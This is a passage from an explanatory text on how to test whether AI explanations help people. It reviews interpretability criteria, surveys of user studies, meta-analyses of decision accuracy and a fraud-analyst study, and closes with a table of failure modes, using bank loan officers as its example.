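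Asking people to think aloud can distort a test too. When 11 people thought aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. A bank can use thinking aloud to find charts that officers misread, but should measure the officers' decisions while they work silently.

### Different criteria for models and for people

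A test of officers' decisions can't show whether an engineer has repaired a network. Orgad and colleagues therefore propose separate criteria for findings that people use to change a model and for explanations that help people decide what to do with its output.

| Criterion | What to test |
|---|---|
| **Changes to the model** | |
| Comparative utility | Does the method beat standard alternatives, such as prompting or fine-tuning? |
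| Mechanistic faithfulness | If someone alters the part of the model that the explanation identifies, does the output change as predicted? |
| Generalisation | Does the finding hold for other inputs, training runs, and types and sizes of model? |
| Specificity | Does this part explain the behaviour better than other parts do, and does altering it leave unrelated behaviour alone? |
| **Users' decisions** | |
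| Task enhancement | Do people make better or faster decisions, or rely on outputs more appropriately? |
| Understandability | Can the intended users follow the explanation in terms they already know? |
| Reliability | Do people get consistent explanations when they repeat a case or change it slightly? |

The criterion of comparative utility matters because researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. The best of several steering methods may still be worse than an instruction in the prompt, as it was in AxBench.

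Mechanistic faithfulness tests an explanation's soundness. Suppose an engineer says that one direction in the credit model's activations raises the estimated risk for applicants with short credit histories. Weakening that direction should lower those estimates. If doing so also changes the estimates for applicants with long histories, the explanation fails on specificity, even though the engineer's claim was true.

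Of the criteria for users' decisions, only task enhancement tests whether people act better. The others can help explain a poor result, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a good one. For example, an explanation that gives the same false reason every time is perfectly consistent. Orgad and colleagues note that researchers often measure understandability for non-experts by how plausible an explanation seems, which is risky when the model is wrong, because a plausible reason may persuade people to accept the error.

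For regulators, Orgad and colleagues suggest asking whether a method makes oversight more feasible. For example, it might let an auditor check a particular risk at a lower cost than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment. Giving a few researchers a deeper understanding of a network wouldn't be enough.

### Researchers seldom test with users

Of the 617 machine-learning papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 77% mainly proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study. The share that tested how users act is probably even lower, because a user study may only ask people which explanation they prefer.

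These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers. To check its answers, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions about individual papers by hand and agreed with the model on 88% of them. There were 20 different questions, so this check is weak evidence of how well the model recognised user studies in particular. The sample also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a smaller check of papers from two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing, about 19% of the papers from one and 20% from the other included user studies.

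Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining an already trained model. Fifteen said they had checked that their explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, and only four had run a user study. Eight hadn't evaluated correctness, and five of those assumed the explanations were right because they matched their expectations. Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

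This survey is too small to represent the whole field. About 71% of respondents worked in academia and 18% in industry, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The question was also about correctness, so someone who had tested only whether an explanation was useful might not have mentioned that test. Still, many respondents judged the methods helpful without a test that could have shown whether they were.

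### Do explanations improve decisions on average?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. The meta-analysis measures each effect as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

$$g=\frac{\text{difference between the groups' averages}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

People given an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people with no help (*g* = 0.52), but only slightly better than people given predictions alone (*g* = 0.09). If individual officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, adding explanations would raise accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points.

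Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Effects averaged 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but chance could account for these differences.

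The people in these studies were classifying cases, not trying to change a decision about themselves, so the counterfactual result doesn't show that recourse fails. Haag also measured overall accuracy, which could rise slightly on average even if people caught a smaller share of errors, as in the 200-case example.

Explanations may work better if people find out whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect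 could be zero or negative.

These numbers aren't comparable with Haag's because Berger and colleagues compared the team with whichever of the person and the AI did better alone, while Haag compared people who saw the AI's explanations with people who saw only its predictions. Suppose the AI alone scores 80%, people who see its predictions score 70%, and people who also see explanations score 75%. The explanations have helped, but the team still does worse than the AI alone.

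None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others to test its effect. The better results in studies with feedback may therefore have other causes. Feedback is also hard to arrange in lending, because a loan may take years to go bad and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Loan officers could instead practise on old files with known outcomes, though these would include only people who had received a loan.

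Explanations have helped in some medical studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study in which some of the AI's recommendations were right and others were wrong. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. But some studies in the review found that clinicians relied too much on the AI, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training also made more accurate final decisions about radiology reports when they had explanations. A bank therefore shouldn't reject an explanation because the average effect is small, or adopt one because it helped people interpret radiology reports.

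### Fraud analysts and paper matching

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a test close to the bank's situation. Their group worked with Feedzai, a financial technology company, whose fraud analysts judged past online purchases. The researchers knew which purchases had been fraudulent. The analysts saw either the model's score alone or the score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, another feature-attribution method. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

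The test used real analysts and real transactions, so its result is strong evidence against assuming that a popular attribution method will help professionals. It doesn't cover other designs, such as warnings about unusual cases.

The group's other project was about matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. The participants were stand-ins doing a simplified version of the task, so this wasn't a field test. People who saw text highlighted by popular methods to explain the model's scores made worse decisions than people who saw only the scores, even though most of them thought the highlights were helpful.

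The researchers then tried a tool that didn't explain the model but highlighted similar sentences and phrases in the two documents people had to match. People made better decisions with this tool than with the scores alone or the explanations. A test therefore needs to compare the explanation with a simpler tool too. If the bank had tested its explanation only against the score, it might not have learned that officers do better with a link to the credit report.

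Tests with professionals are slow and expensive, so Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening explanations first with a simulated user. The designer trains a program to make the decision from exactly what a person would see, such as a transaction, its fraud score and an explanation, then measures the program's accuracy on new cases. If the explanation doesn't improve the program's decisions, it may contain little useful information. In the fraud project, the simulated results agreed with the disappointing results from the analysts. A simulated user can't replace a test with people, who may overlook information that a program uses or accept a score without reading further.

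### What to do when a test fails

A failed test is more useful if the designer can tell what went wrong. The separate counts, completion times and comparison groups can point to different problems:

| Failure | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | People accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones | Flag likely errors; link reasons to records people can check; have people decide first on flagged cases |
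| Unwarranted distrust | People override more right answers | Look for true but odd-looking reasons and explain them; show how often the model is right on similar cases |
| Ignored explanation | Decisions match those of people who saw only the score, and few people open the explanation | Put the fact they need on the first screen, or drop the explanation |
| Too much detail | People take longer but decide no better than with a shorter version | Use the shortest version that works as well |
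| Misread explanation | People give the wrong meaning for a number or make the same mistake repeatedly | Reword it and test it again before changing its length |
| No way to act | People can say what should change but don't complete the step | Add the missing control, or suggest a feasible step |
| False advice | People follow the advice, but the decision doesn't change | Run the model on the proposed change before giving the advice; promise to honour it for a fixed period |
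| Harmful side effects | The targeted behaviour improves, but unrelated answers get worse | Narrow or weaken the change, or try a prompt instead |
| Unnecessary explanation | People do as well or better with a simpler tool | Use the simpler tool |
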